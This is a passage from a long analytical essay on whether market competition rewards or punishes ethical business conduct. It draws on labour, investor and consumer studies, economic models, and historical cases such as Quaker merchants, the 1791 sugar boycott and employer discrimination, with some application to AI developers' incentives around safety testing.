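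The 92 workers in the control group wanted at least 15.8 cents on average, and the 342 who read about the company's giving wanted 14.0 cents, or 11% less. That difference was only marginally significant, so it could fairly easily be due to chance. The effect was clearer among workers with perfect approval ratings. They normally asked for about 7 cents more than the others, but those who read the message gave up about 6 of those cents. In a second experiment, a real start-up hired freelancers on Elance, a website for larger and better-paid jobs. Freelancers who learned about the company's social responsibility bid 44% less for the same work.

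Burbano's survey of the workers in the first experiment suggests that they took the message as a sign that the company would treat them fairly. This favors responsible employers, because even selfish workers want fair treatment. The result is less encouraging for premise 4, that the advantage depends on conduct and not its appearance, because the workers could not check the message and accepted less money from a company that did not exist.

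Ethical conduct can also help an employer attract applicants. Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, set up their own firm and hired real workers, varying the wage and whether the job advertisement mentioned the firm's social responsibility. Mentioning it brought in 25% more applicants, about as many as a 36% wage increase would have. The people it attracted were also more productive and did better work. Social responsibility and higher pay worked best together, so the results don't support offering good values in place of good wages.

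These were short jobs with new employers, and people may choose a career differently. For evidence on ordinary employment, Frank, in *What price the moral high ground?*, compared the wages of a large sample of college graduates. Even crude measures of a job's moral satisfaction explained more of the differences in pay than the usual measures of education and skill. Women chose morally satisfying jobs more often, but men who chose them gave up just as much pay. Frank also quotes a retail executive who thought his shop's reputation made its staff more courteous, although "probably we pay a little less" than other stores.

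A study of more than 100,000 full-time employees in Norway also found lower wages at firms with a reputation for responsibility, according to IZA World of Labor's *Do responsible employers attract responsible employees?*, a review by the economist Karine Nyborg. Almost all of the difference came from men's wages, and Nyborg suggests that the job categories may have been too broad to reveal a similar effect for women. However, *The impact of corporate social responsibility on employee performance and cost* reports that staff at responsible companies perform better but cost more. Both results could be correct if responsible firms pay a given person less but hire more capable people, or if firms earn their reputation partly by treating staff well.

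Nyborg argues that lower pay can even improve recruitment, because people who care only about money will go elsewhere, leaving the firm with applicants who have other reasons to work hard. A laboratory experiment supports this. Participants chose between a group whose members each received an extra 50 kroner and one that gave a similar sum to the Red Cross for each member. Within each group of three, members could keep their money or contribute it to a common pot, which the researchers doubled and divided equally. Each krone contributed returned only two-thirds of a krone to the person who gave it, so a selfish member would contribute nothing. Members of the Red Cross groups contributed more from the start and kept contributing when the game was repeated, while cooperation in the other groups soon collapsed.

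An employer gains most from conscientious people when it cannot easily monitor their work. If a company can count the boxes someone packs, it can pay by the box. It is much harder to tell whether an engineer looked for faults as carefully as possible, so an engineer who cares about finding them is worth more.

An employer's good deeds could also make staff behave worse, if they feel that the company's generosity excuses some slacking of their own. In a field experiment by John List and Fatemeh Momeni, workers shirked more after hearing about the company's charity. But in a study by Burbano and Chiles, news of the employer's social responsibility reduced misreporting by workers about as much as asking them to sign an honour code did. The effect on how people work is therefore less certain than the effect on who applies.

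### Investors

Investors can reward a responsible company by accepting a lower return. If enough of them refuse to own tobacco shares, the price of those shares falls until other investors are willing to buy them. Those buyers then earn a higher return, and the tobacco company raises less money for each share it sells. Companies that investors don't shun can therefore raise money more cheaply.

Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk looked for this effect in a 2009 study of US alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies. Pension funds and other institutions that face social pressure owned less of these "sin" stocks than other investors did. The stocks also returned roughly 3 percentage points a year more than comparable ones. If investors' disapproval caused the entire difference, it would be a substantial penalty for the companies. But Hong and Kacperczyk pointed out that the difference could also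 reflect the risk of lawsuits, for which any investor would want compensation.

Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen later estimated how much disapproval alone could raise a company's cost of capital, which is the return it has to offer investors. In their model, the effect depends on how much of the world's investment money belongs to people who refuse to own the shares, how large the shunned companies are as a share of the market, and how closely their shares move with those of other companies. If a bank sells its oil shares, a buyer who doesn't object to oil needs only a small discount when the shares are a good substitute for others. Using realistic values for these factors, they found an effect too small to change companies' investment decisions. They also found no detectable effect when companies gained or lost a good rating for their environmental and social conduct.

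They concluded that investors who want to change a company should keep their shares and use their votes. This makes the ordinary stock market a weak source of earned advantage. But a young private company raises money from a few investors who are harder to replace, so one investor's preferences can matter a great deal.

### Do responsible firms perform better?

If these rewards outweigh the costs, responsible firms should be more profitable. A 2009 meta-analysis by Joshua Margolis, Hillary Anger Elfenbein and James Walsh combined 251 studies of the question and found an average correlation of 0.13 between social and financial performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring the correlation shows that less than 2% of the variation in financial performance goes along with differences in conduct. More recent studies tended to find an even weaker relationship.

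The correlation between ethical conduct and profit varied with how researchers measured conduct. It was relatively strong when they relied on outsiders' impressions or companies' own reports, and among the weakest when they relied on third-party audits. This pattern suggests that the market may reward a good image more than good conduct. People may also assume that a profitable company is a good one, which would create a correlation even if conduct had no effect on profit.

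Robert Eccles, Ioannis Ioannou and George Serafeim reported a more encouraging result in 2014. They identified 90 US companies that had adopted many environmental and social policies by 1993 and matched each with a similar company that had adopted few. A dollar invested in the first group at the start of 1993 would have grown to $22.60 by the end of 2010 (roughly 19% a year), compared with $15.40 in the second (roughly 16% a year). The study became one of the most widely cited pieces of evidence that responsibility pays.

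Andrew King, a management scholar, tried and failed to reproduce the study's result. The comparison depends heavily on which 90 companies are chosen as matches, since a few very successful firms in either group can change its total return. Even a successful replication would have covered only one group of companies over one period, in a country whose stock market was rising quickly for much of that time. After King's work, the original result is too uncertain to support premise 2.

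It is also hard to tell from studies of this kind whether good conduct raises profit or profit pays for good conduct. Managers have considerable freedom in how they spend profit. Reinhardt, Stavins and Vietor (2008), in *Corporate Social Responsibility Through an Economic Lens*, describe how Occidental Petroleum decided in 1989 to spend $120 million, nearly half its yearly profit, on an art museum named after its chief executive. A Delaware court upheld the decision, and US courts rarely overrule managers who can claim some link to the company's long-term interests. A researcher who compared companies' profits with their gifts to the arts might mistake gifts that only rich companies can afford for a cause of their wealth.

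A third factor may also affect both a company's social responsibility and how much competition it faces. For example, Flammer (2015) suggests that chief executives who think long-term may invest more in social responsibility and also choose industries with little competition, where they have more freedom to do so. Established companies may also use responsible policies to discourage new competitors. Similar doubts apply to *Can Socially Responsible Firms Survive Competition*, which reports higher productivity at firms that match their employees' gifts to charity. The result holds after accounting for the large number of high-tech firms with such schemes, but good managers might still introduce matching schemes and raise productivity by other means.

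Flammer dealt with this problem more convincingly in another study, by comparing companies whose shareholders narrowly approved a proposal on social responsibility with companies whose shareholders narrowly rejected one. A company where 51% voted in favour is probably much like one where 49% did, so later differences between them are likely to come from the proposals themselves. Share prices rose when such proposals passed, and profits, sales growth and labour productivity later improved. This is stronger evidence that responsible conduct can improve performance. But the study covers only proposals that about half of the shareholders supported, and shareholders are more likely to support proposals they expect to be profitable.

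### How the advantages compare with the costs

Suppose a firm has sales of $100 million, pays $40 million in wages and has $50 million of shareholders' money. It keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar of sales after the cost of serving the customer. The table shows what it would gain each year if the experimental results applied to it.

| Source of the advantage | Measured effect | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
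| Customers | 10% more sales, as with the coffee label | $3.0 million |
| Staff | 11% lower pay, as in Burbano's first experiment | $4.4 million |
| Investors | A required return 3 percentage points lower, as with sin stocks | $1.5 million |

The total is $8.9 million, or about 9% of sales. This estimate is generous because it adds up results from very different settings and assumes they all apply at once. If Berk and van Binsbergen are right, the gain from investors is close to zero. If the difference in pay was also due to chance, only the $3 million from customers is left. But the firm could gain more than the table shows if it attracted better applicants, as Hedblom and colleagues found, and they raised its productivity.

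Conduct that costs 2% of sales would pay for itself even on the lowest of these estimates, but conduct that costs 15% would not, even on the highest. Refusing a $40 million contract, like the ministry's in the earlier story, would cost this firm $12 million a year in profit, more than all three gains combined. The developer in the story gained overall only because hospitals and other customers moved $60 million of business to it, a far stronger reaction than the coffee shoppers had.

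The gains also depend on a firm being more responsible than its competitors. A responsible employer attracts more applicants partly because its competitors look worse, so it will lose some of that advantage if they improve. Nyborg expects that in competitive markets the extra costs and the savings will eventually cancel out, leaving responsible and ordinary firms equally profitable.

Most of these effects also change a firm's sales or costs only once, like the hospitals' move in the earlier story. If rivals' sales stay the same, a label that adds 10% to a firm's sales would raise its market share from 20% to about 21.6% and leave it there.

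## How competition can penalise ethical conduct

Suppose every firm in an industry sells its product for $100 a unit and has costs of $98. One firm starts spending $5 a unit on filtering its waste water, which makes no difference to its customers, staff or investors. Its costs rise to $103, so it loses $3 on every unit. If it raises its price to cover the loss, its customers will buy from its competitors, so it has to stop filtering or close.

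Baumol and Batey Blackman (1992), in *Perfect Markets and Easy Virtue*, made this objection about perfectly competitive markets, where firms sell the same thing and newcomers can enter freely. Ponthière and Stevens (2024), in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, quote the book's claim that such markets "impose vice rather than virtue" and set out the reasoning. Spending on good works that doesn't help a firm make or sell its product raises its costs just as waste would, so a less scrupulous competitor can undercut it. The book allowed that a firm with some power over its price can afford good works, and that any firm can afford those that also attract customers or recruits. The objection therefore applies only to conduct that earns the firm nothing.

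In the same example, if a law makes every firm filter its water, all of them have costs of $103 and the price rises to about $105. The firm that wanted to filter anyway is no longer at a disadvantage.

Without a law, even a cheaper filter may not solve the problem. If it costs $1 a unit, the firm still makes a profit of $1, and on Alchian's view some profit is enough to survive. But if investors can earn the equivalent of $2 elsewhere, the firm will have trouble raising money and will slowly shrink.

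### Spare profit

If the firm could charge $120 because its customers had few alternatives, the $5 filter would only reduce its profit from $22 to $17. Roe (2021), in *Corporate Purpose and Corporate Competition*, argues that this is why public pressure on companies to serve a wider purpose can succeed in some industries but not others. In a competitive industry, a company has to refuse or comply in words only, unless the new conduct is profitable. A company with spare profit can comply and still attract capital. Roe notes that Milton Friedman's case for pursuing profit alone suited the competitive economy that most people thought the United States had in 1970.

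Roe thinks spare profits have grown since then, though economists disagree about why. Competition may have weakened, or it may have become a contest in which one or two winners take most of an industry. Companies may also have become less eager to compete because the same large investment funds own shares in all of them. Any of these would leave companies with more money to share. Big profits also attract political attention, so a company may spend some of its profits on good works to protect the rest.

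Where competition is strong, Roe expects pressure on a single company to fail. To work, the pressure has to apply to the whole industry, as a tax does, or the companies or their common investors have to coordinate. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for coordination for a similar reason.

Spare profit only partly supports the selection argument, because careless firms can have it too. A developer that makes $22 of profit on every $120 of sales can lose many of its customers over a scandal and carry on as before. Weak competition therefore lets an ethical firm survive but puts little pressure on its rivals to shrink or copy it.

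### How bad practices spread

Competition can also change the conduct of owners who, unlike the firm with the filter, still have a choice. *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (Shleifer, 2004) treats ethical conduct as something that owners pay for and buy less of when their income falls. Suppose a factory employs only adults, makes shoes for $17 a pair and sells them for $20. A rival hires children, cuts its costs to $13 and lowers its price to $18. If the first owner matches that price, he earns $1 a pair instead of $3. He may have been glad to give up some profit to avoid hiring children when he earned $3, but feel he can't afford to now. If the rival lowers its price to $16, he must hire children or close.

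Shleifer argues that people blame greed for conduct that competition has spread. One greedy owner may be enough to start a practice, and the others follow because their prices have fallen. In the terms of the selection argument, the practice spreads by copying, and market selection removes owners who refuse to adopt it.

His analysis of bribery shows which bad practices have this effect. Suppose an importer owes a $10 tariff, and a customs officer offers to waive it for a $4 bribe. The importer saves $6 and can undercut honest competitors, and neither party has a reason to tell the police. Suppose instead that the officer collects the $10 tariff and demands $4 on top. This bribe raises the importer's costs, so competition doesn't favour importers who pay it, and they have good reason to complain. The second kind of bribery can still spread in countries where officials buy their posts, because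 only those who collect bribes can afford them.

Shleifer also discusses university sport, executive pay and the manipulation of company accounts. During the technology boom of the late 1990s, companies that exaggerated their earnings could raise money cheaply and buy other companies with their overpriced shares. An honest company might run out of cash or be bought by one of these competitors. AI developers that depend on investors to cover their losses face a similar temptation to exaggerate.

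Shleifer doubts that customers will solve such problems, because most of them want cheap shoes now and don't care who made them. Moral pressure works better on a company such as Nike, which earns spare profit from its famous name, than on a subcontractor with no profit to spare. Regulation can help, but it often fails where enforcement is weak. Shleifer is still hopeful about the long run, because competition makes societies richer, and richer societies are more willing to pay for ethical conduct and tend to adopt more inclusive moral views. That process takes decades, so it gives little support to premise 6, which requires selection to work before serious harm occurs.

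### Who suffers the harm

Markets do punish some misconduct severely. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin (2008) studied 585 US companies that regulators had pursued for misstating their accounts. The companies lost 38% of their market value on average as the news came out. Part of this loss corrected share prices that the false accounts had inflated. For every dollar of inflated value, a company lost that dollar, another $0.36 for expected legal penalties, and $2.71 that the researchers attributed to its damaged reputation.

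Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly (2005) did a similar study of environmental violations. Share prices fell when the news came out, but by about as much as the legal penalties alone would explain.

| | Accounting fraud | Environmental violations |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 585 companies, 1978–2002 | 478 violations, 1980–2000 |
| Main victims | The company's own investors | People outside the company |
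| Reputational loss per $1 of legal penalties | About $7.50 | Close to zero |

A supplier who learns that a company has lied to its investors has reason to fear that it will lie to suppliers too. The supplier learns much less about their own risk from hearing that the company has polluted a river. The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of offence differ in other ways, and the fraud study concerns investors more than customers.

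John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo (2017) studied companies that British financial regulators had punished. The average reputational loss was nearly nine times the financial penalty, but only companies that had wronged customers or investors suffered it. When a company had wronged anyone else, its share price did not fall and may have risen slightly.

This is a serious problem for premise 2, because ethical conduct includes protecting people who never deal with the firm. In the story of the ministry's contract, the hospitals left the rival because they feared for their own records. If the tool had posed no risk to anyone's records, for example because it guided weapons, the hospitals would have had less reason to leave.

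### When customers want lax standards

Some customers gain from harm to outsiders and will reward a firm for causing it. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel (2013) found an example in New York State, where drivers take their cars to private garages for emissions tests. A driver whose car fails has to pay for repairs, but if the car wrongly passes, other people breathe most of the pollution. So the driver would prefer a lenient garage, even though leniency is illegal.

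The researchers analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors were more likely to pass a car, and more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Areas with many garages may differ in other ways that affect test results, but the loss of customers after a failed test fits the theory that garages competed through leniency. Price competition was restricted, so garages had few other ways to compete.

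The ministry in the story is this kind of customer, since it wants a tool for what the tool will do to other people. If most of a developer's revenue came from such customers, stronger competition for them would make refusing them more expensive.

### Why competition may make no difference

A garage owner could defend himself with the replacement argument that if he fails the car, the garage down the road will pass it. In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) identify three premises behind this excuse: the supplier would like to behave ethically but would lose business by doing so, he judges his conduct by its consequences, and customers prefer the unethical service. Customers may prefer it because the harm falls on others, because they give in to a short-term desire, as with opioids, or because the supplier has misled them. Dewatripont and Tirole accept that all this can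 be true, but deny that stronger competition must therefore make suppliers behave worse.

Suppose a clinic with 100 patients gives sick notes to people who aren't ill, and its owner is thinking of becoming a little stricter. The change would make the clinic worth $1 less to each patient. If competition is weak, the clinic might earn $20 on each patient and lose 5 of them, which would cost it $100. If competition is strong, it would lose more patients, perhaps 25. But strong competition would also have forced down its fees, so that it earned only $4 on each patient, and the loss would again be $100.

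The two costs match because the clinic can keep all its patients by cutting its fee by $1, which costs $100 however strong the competition is. Stronger competition makes customers quicker to leave, but it also reduces the profit from keeping each one. If the owner's conscience makes the stricter policy worth $1.20 per patient to her, or $120 in total, she will adopt it in both markets.

In general, a supplier will keep improving its conduct until

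αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)

Here a is how ethical the conduct is, and each term measures the effect, per unit sold, of a small improvement in it. On the left, W′(a) is the benefit to society and α is the weight the supplier gives that benefit relative to profit. On the right, c′(a) is the extra cost of production and φ′(a) is the loss to the customer, which is negative if customers like the improvement. In the clinic's case the left side is $1.20, c′ is zero and φ′ is $1, so the owner should become stricter. The equation does not depend on how many competitors she has or how easily patients can switch. The level of ethics depends on what people value. These people include staff and investors, who reduce the supplier's costs if they accept less money from an ethical firm.

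The result holds only if prices can change. Suppose a regulator fixes the clinic's fee so that it earns $20 on each patient, and competition is strong enough that a stricter policy would drive away 25 patients. The policy would then cost $500, and the owner values being strict at only $120, so she stays lax. The emissions garages have the same problem when they cannot make up for strict tests by charging less. But if patients preferred a strict clinic and the fee were still fixed, becoming stricter would bring in 25 patients and $500, so stronger competition would improve the clinic's conduct.

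It also requires the cost of ethical conduct to grow in proportion to sales, which isn't true of much AI safety work. Testing a model before release costs the same however many people later use it. Dewatripont and Tirole's more general equation divides such a cost by the number of units sold. A $10 million test costs $1 per customer for a developer with 10 million customers, but $5 for one with 2 million. If more competition means smaller developers, each will have less reason to test thoroughly, even if its managers care as much as before.

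Dewatripont and Tirole disagree with Shleifer mainly about whether a supplier's ethics depend on income. The clinic's owner would give up $1.20 per patient whether she was rich or poor, while Shleifer's factory owner cares less about child labour as his profit falls. If Shleifer is right about this, competition can weaken a supplier's ethics even when prices are free to change.

### The exception for highly ethical suppliers

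Dewatripont and Tirole make an exception for suppliers that already charge no more than their costs. Non-profit organisations often price this way, as do profit-seeking firms whose owners have unusually strong scruples. A clinic that does so cannot compensate patients for stricter rules by cutting its fee. If customers prefer lax conduct and competition is very strong, such suppliers must become almost as lax as the least ethical profit-seeking firm or lose their customers. In the model, a single profit-seeking newcomer can lower standards in a market that had consisted entirely of non-profits.

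Dewatripont and Tirole cite US hospitals, where non-profits that faced more competition from profit-seeking hospitals tied managers' pay and job security more closely to financial results. They therefore suggest protecting highly ethical suppliers from profit-seeking competitors, or using legal forms that let managers put a social goal ahead of profit. They consider these remedies better than weakening competition in general.

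The selection argument works only if the most ethical developer grows faster than the others, and the exception applies to that developer. Even a developer with profit to spare becomes less attractive to customers who dislike its scruples. Dewatripont and Tirole's main result is a good answer to the claim that competition corrupts everyone, but it gives no reason to expect ethical firms to gain market share.

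Ponthière and Stevens argue that the exception can also apply when customers want ethical conduct. In their version of the equation, the weight of a supplier's ethical concerns is divided by 1 + γ, where γ measures how hard it is for the firm to break even. It is zero for a firm with comfortable profits and can grow without limit as competition increases. If γ reaches 3, a concern worth $1.20 to the owner affects the firm's conduct as if it were worth $0.30. In the extreme case, only customers' preferences affect that conduct, much as Baumol's example implies.

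They also doubt that people's purchases fully express their values. In a 2018 study by Frey and Pirscher, a sizeable minority of participants said they cared about the welfare of farm animals but would not pay more for it. Some may have objected to treating the matter as a purchase. If people value better treatment for hens at $1 a box of eggs but will pay only $0.40 more in a shop, farmers will respond to the $0.40. The hens may then be treated equally poorly with or without competition.

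### Experiments on markets and morals

Armin Falk and Nora Szech (2013) ran an experiment to test whether markets weaken people's values. They offered participants in Germany money to let a laboratory mouse die. The mice were healthy but no longer needed for research, and would have been killed without the experiment. When participants decided alone, 46% accepted €10 or less. Others took part in a market, where a seller who had been given a mouse could bargain with a buyer over how to split €20. If they made a deal, the mouse died. The share of sellers who agreed to €10 or less was 72% in markets with one buyer and one seller, and 76% in markets with several of each.

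Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir (2023) repeated the experiment and found the same difference, but the traders had gone through a series of rounds, while the people deciding alone had chosen only once. When they added conditions that separated repetition from trading, they found that repetition explained the difference. Someone who has held out for several rounds may give in, with or without a market.

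The result of a single experiment can depend heavily on its design, so Christoph Huber and colleagues (2023) asked many research teams to design their own tests of whether competition affects moral behaviour, then ran 45 of the designs with more than 18,000 participants. On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. If behaviour follows a bell curve, this means the typical person under competition behaved less morally than about 54% of those not competing, compared with 50% if competition had no effect. The results varied considerably between designs, so the average is a poor guide to any particular market.

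Dewatripont and Tirole describe another experiment, by Falk, Thomas Neuber and Szech, in which eight people each chose between taking €10 and helping to save a mouse, which would survive only if all eight gave up the money. Many more people took the €10 than when one person alone decided whether the mouse lived. This supports the idea that people behave worse when they think someone else will cause the harm anyway. In an experiment by Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao, sellers chose their price and whether to make a clean or a polluting product. Stronger competition did not reduce their concern for the people the pollution would harm. This fits Dewatripont and Tirole's result, which predicts no such reduction when prices are free to change.

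All these experiments were short and involved small sums, and no participant's company could fail. They provide evidence on whether competition changes people's values, but not on whether it drives ethical firms out of business. The small average effect found by Huber and colleagues therefore does not weaken Baumol's objection.

### When competition improves conduct

To isolate the effect of competition on real firms, Flammer studied US manufacturers that faced more foreign competition after large cuts in import tariffs between 1992 and 2005. These manufacturers increased their social responsibility compared with similar companies that the cuts did not affect, which is the opposite of what one would expect from Baumol's example.

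Flammer's explanation is that companies used responsible conduct to distinguish themselves from foreign rivals, whom they might have struggled to beat on price. She cites John Replogle, then head of the household goods company Seventh Generation, who warned that companies without sustainable practices "will perish", though Seventh Generation's customers may care more about the environment than most people. Flammer also relied on ratings of companies' social and environmental performance, which may miss harm that outsiders cannot see. Her result is good evidence that competition can encourage visible forms of responsibility, but weaker evidence about hidden ones.

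Philippe Aghion, Roland Bénabou, Ralf Martin and Alexandra Roulet (2023) found a similar pattern in the car industry. They examined patents from more than 8,500 firms in about 40 countries and surveys of people's willingness to pay to protect the environment. Firms developed more clean technology when they sold in countries where people cared about the environment, and this effect was stronger where there was more competition.

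In their model, a cleaner car lets a firm escape price competition. Suppose customers would pay $500 extra for one. If identical cars have driven profits down to zero, a firm that develops a cleaner car can earn up to $500 on each sale. If weak competition already gives every firm a comfortable profit, the cleaner car may mostly replace sales that were already profitable, so the firm gains less by developing it. Patents measure invention, not pollution, but the study shows that competition can increase the reward for developing something that benefits outsiders.

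Managers in the model don't need to care about the environment, because their customers do. Competition can lead companies to serve any other customer preference in the same way. Dewatripont and Tirole describe an experiment by Weber and Sili Zhang in which competing sellers paid to support whichever causes their buyers favoured. If the buyers had favoured harmful causes, the same incentive would presumably have led the sellers to support those.

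### What decides the direction

The studies conflict less when sorted by what customers want and whether firms can change their prices. The table combines Dewatripont and Tirole's predictions with the evidence on how stronger competition affects conduct.

| What customers want | If prices are fixed | If prices can change |
|---|---|---|
| Worse conduct | Conduct gets worse, as in emissions testing | Most firms don't change, but ethical firms that barely break even get worse |
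| Better conduct that they can recognise | Conduct improves | Conduct stays the same or improves, as with clean car patents |
| Neither, because they don't know or don't care | Little change | Ethical firms that barely break even get worse, as in Baumol's example |

The more spare profit a firm has, the more freely it can follow its conscience in any of the cases in the table. A firm with none has to do what its customers want. If customers don't give it a reason to behave well, legal penalties can, as they did for the companies that broke environmental laws.

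AI developers compete in several of these situations at once. Competition for hospitals' business should make models more accurate, but it gives developers little reason to test whether a model could help a stranger build a weapon. Users of free chatbots may prefer one that flatters them, and a developer whose chatbot gives honest criticism cannot offer them a lower price to compensate. Competition to release a model first creates a similar problem, because customers who have settled on a rival's product may not switch for a lower price.

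## Historical cases of markets and ethical conduct

### Quaker merchants and manufacturers

The Quakers, a Protestant sect that formed in England around 1650, are the usual example of honesty making people rich. Their founder, George Fox, told shopkeepers to name one price and keep to it, because asking for more than they would accept was a kind of lie. He recalled in his journal that Quaker tradesmen lost customers at first, but that business returned once people learned that a child sent to a Quaker shop would be treated as well as an adult. Quakers later helped found Barclays and Lloyds banks, and three Quaker families, the Cadburys, Frys and Rowntrees, led the British chocolate industry.

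Customers gained directly from fixed prices and could check them by asking a neighbour what she had paid. Department stores adopted the practice in the nineteenth century, mainly because they employed too many clerks to trust each one to bargain. No law required fixed prices, so they spread as shops copied one another for their own commercial reasons.

Promises were harder to check in overseas trade, where a London merchant who shipped cloth to Philadelphia waited months to learn whether his agent had sold it honestly. Some historians think Quakers did well in this trade because their local assemblies, called meetings, punished members who cheated, so a Quaker had more to lose by cheating than other merchants. After reading this explanation, the economic historian Esther Sahle went through the London meeting's records from the 1660s onwards, as she recalls in *Quakers in the British Atlantic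 World, c.1660-1800* (Boydell & Brewer). Sahle (2017) concluded that London Quakers began to police business regularly only after 1750, as part of a wider effort to promote the sect's reputation. They had become the most prominent trading community in the region decades earlier, so the policing cannot explain their success.

Her later book also casts doubt on the idea that Quakers had business ethics of their own. *Considering the Quaker Way of Business* (Bell, 2022) quotes a review of the book by the historian Robynne Rogers Healey, who reports that Quaker and non-Quaker writers gave merchants much the same advice. Quakers may still have followed the advice more faithfully than other people, but their success has other possible causes. English law kept them out of the universities and public office, which left trade as one of the few careers open to ambitious members. Meetings also expelled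 many members who went bankrupt, which would make Quakers seem better at business than they were, because the expelled members no longer counted as Quakers.

The Cadburys' history shows more clearly which kinds of ethical conduct were profitable. In the early 1860s their firm was close to failing and, like its competitors, bulked out its cocoa with starch. In 1866 it launched a pure cocoa and advertised its purity, while chemists and medical journals were exposing adulterated food. Sales recovered, and Cadbury eventually became Britain's largest chocolate maker. Parliament tightened the law on adulteration in 1872 and 1875, which stopped competitors from saving money by deceiving customers.

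People who drank Cadbury's cocoa benefited from its purity but were not affected by how the people who grew it were treated. Lowell Satre's *Chocolate on Trial* (2005) describes how William Cadbury heard in 1901 that the labourers on São Tomé, the Portuguese island that supplied about half of the firm's cocoa, were in effect slaves. The firm pressed Portugal for reform but kept buying there until 1909. When a newspaper accused it of hypocrisy, the firm sued for libel and won, but the jury awarded it only a farthing, the smallest British coin. The company kept growing throughout this period.

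### Slave-grown sugar

In 1791 William Fox published a pamphlet urging the British to give up sugar from the West Indies, where slaves grew it. The pamphlet ran to 25 editions and sold 70,000 copies, according to Rendell's *Slave sugar and the boycott of 1791*. Tatke's *East Indian Sugar* (2021) puts the number distributed in Britain and America at over 200,000. Fox calculated that a family using five pounds of sugar a week would save one person from slavery or death by abstaining for 21 months, and that 38,000 such families would end the slave trade to the British islands.

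The campaigner Thomas Clarkson estimated that about 300,000 had joined the boycott, though later writers disagree about whether he meant people or families. The Conversation's *Ethical US consumers struggled to pressure the sugar industry to abandon slavery* places all 300,000 in Manchester, which had fewer than 100,000 inhabitants. Rendell writes that grocers reported that demand had fallen by a third. Even if these numbers are too high, the boycott probably exceeded Fox's target, but the slave trade continued for another 16 years.

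Fox had assumed that planters would grow one pound less sugar for every pound a family gave up. But if buyers normally take 100 tonnes and boycotters give up 30, the price falls, and other people might buy 10 tonnes more. Planters then sell 80 tonnes rather than 70, which undoes a third of the boycott. In the early 1790s the price of sugar actually rose, because a slave uprising that began in August 1791 wrecked production in the French colony of Saint-Domingue (now Haiti), then the world's largest producer. British planters could sell in Europe what they did not sell at home.

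Sellers of sugar made without slave labour could have gained from the boycott. Some shops offered sugar from India, but it carried a higher import duty than West Indian sugar until 1836. Buyers also had to trust the seller's word on where the sugar came from, and slavery existed in India too, which is why Tatke asks whether Indian sugar was ever free of slavery. James Wright, a Quaker merchant in Suffolk, announced in 1792 that he would stop selling sugar until he could find a supply with less connection to slavery. This was ethical conduct in the strict sense, and he lost the business of every customer who still wanted sugar.

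The boycott had more effect on politics. It drew women and children, who could not vote, into a campaign that sent more than 500 petitions to Parliament in 1792. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and passed an act to end slavery in most of the empire in 1833, paying slave owners £20 million in compensation.

The Sugar Act of 1846 began to remove Britain's extra duty on foreign sugar, including sugar from Cuba and Brazil, where slavery was still legal. Britain had boycotted slave-grown sugar two generations earlier and had since paid to free its own slaves, but it bought more of this sugar when it became cheaper. *The Price and Welfare Consequences of the British Sugar Act of 1846*, which uses monthly prices and import volumes from 1840 to 1853, finds that British consumers gained considerably from more trade with the slave economies.

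In the United States, the free produce movement tried to build a separate market for goods made without slave labour. Its supporters, many of them Quakers, opened about fifty shops between the 1810s and the 1860s. Cotton grown by free workers was scarce and often expensive, and customers complained about the quality of the cloth. The shops stayed small, and most soon closed. The American cotton crop grew roughly fivefold between 1830 and 1860. According to The Conversation, American consumers had less success than the British. Slavery in the United States ended through a war and a constitutional amendment in 1865.

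### Discriminating employers

Gary Becker argued in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) that competition punishes prejudice. He described a prejudiced employer as someone who acts as if hiring a woman, say, costs more than her wage. If women earn w_f, men earn w_m and both work equally well, such an employer hires men whenever

w_f × (1 + d) > w_m

Here d measures the strength of the employer's prejudice. Suppose women earn $30,000, men earn $37,500 and d is 0.3. The employer then acts as if hiring a woman would cost him $39,000, so he hires a man.

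If he needs 20 workers, he pays $750,000 in wages, while a competitor who hires only women pays $600,000. If each has sales of $1 million and other costs of $200,000, he makes $50,000 and the competitor makes $200,000, which the competitor can use to expand or cut prices. This employer loses money through bad conduct, unlike the firm in the earlier example, which paid extra to filter its waste water. A competitor can exploit his mistake just by looking for cheap labour, even without any concern for women.

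As such competitors expand, they bid up women's wages until the gap closes. At that point a prejudiced employer can hire only men without paying extra, so competition may end unequal pay while leaving some workplaces closed to women. An owner who is content with $50,000 can also keep discriminating for years, since he still makes a profit.

Sandra Black and Philip Strahan tested the theory on American banks in a 2001 study. Until the 1970s, state laws limited where banks could open branches, which protected them from competition. The states removed these limits at different times, so Black and Strahan could compare wages before and after. Men's wages in banking fell by about 12% and women's by about 3%, and women's share of management jobs rose. The protected banks had apparently been sharing their extra profits mainly with men. Competition narrowed the pay gap without raising women's wages.

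*Competition and Gender Prejudice* (Weber and Zulehner, 2009) tracked the survival of Austrian start-ups, treating a low share of female employees relative to the industry average as a sign of prejudice. Firms that started with the lowest shares closed about 18 months earlier than firms with a typical share, and the low-share firms that survived hired more women over time. Both market selection and change within firms therefore pushed in the direction Becker predicted. Firms with unusually many women did no better than typical ones, so the market did not reward employers for exceeding the norm. A low share of women might also be a sign of generally poor management, which would itself shorten a firm's life.

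Discrimination can persist for decades even under fierce competition. South Carolina's textile mills competed in a national market, yet they employed almost no Black workers in production for half a century. James Heckman and Brook Payner showed in 1989 that Black employment in the mills barely changed until about 1965, when it rose sharply. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 had just banned discrimination by employers, and the federal government was threatening to withhold contracts. A 1915 state law had also contributed to the discrimination by requiring mills to keep Black and white workers apart.

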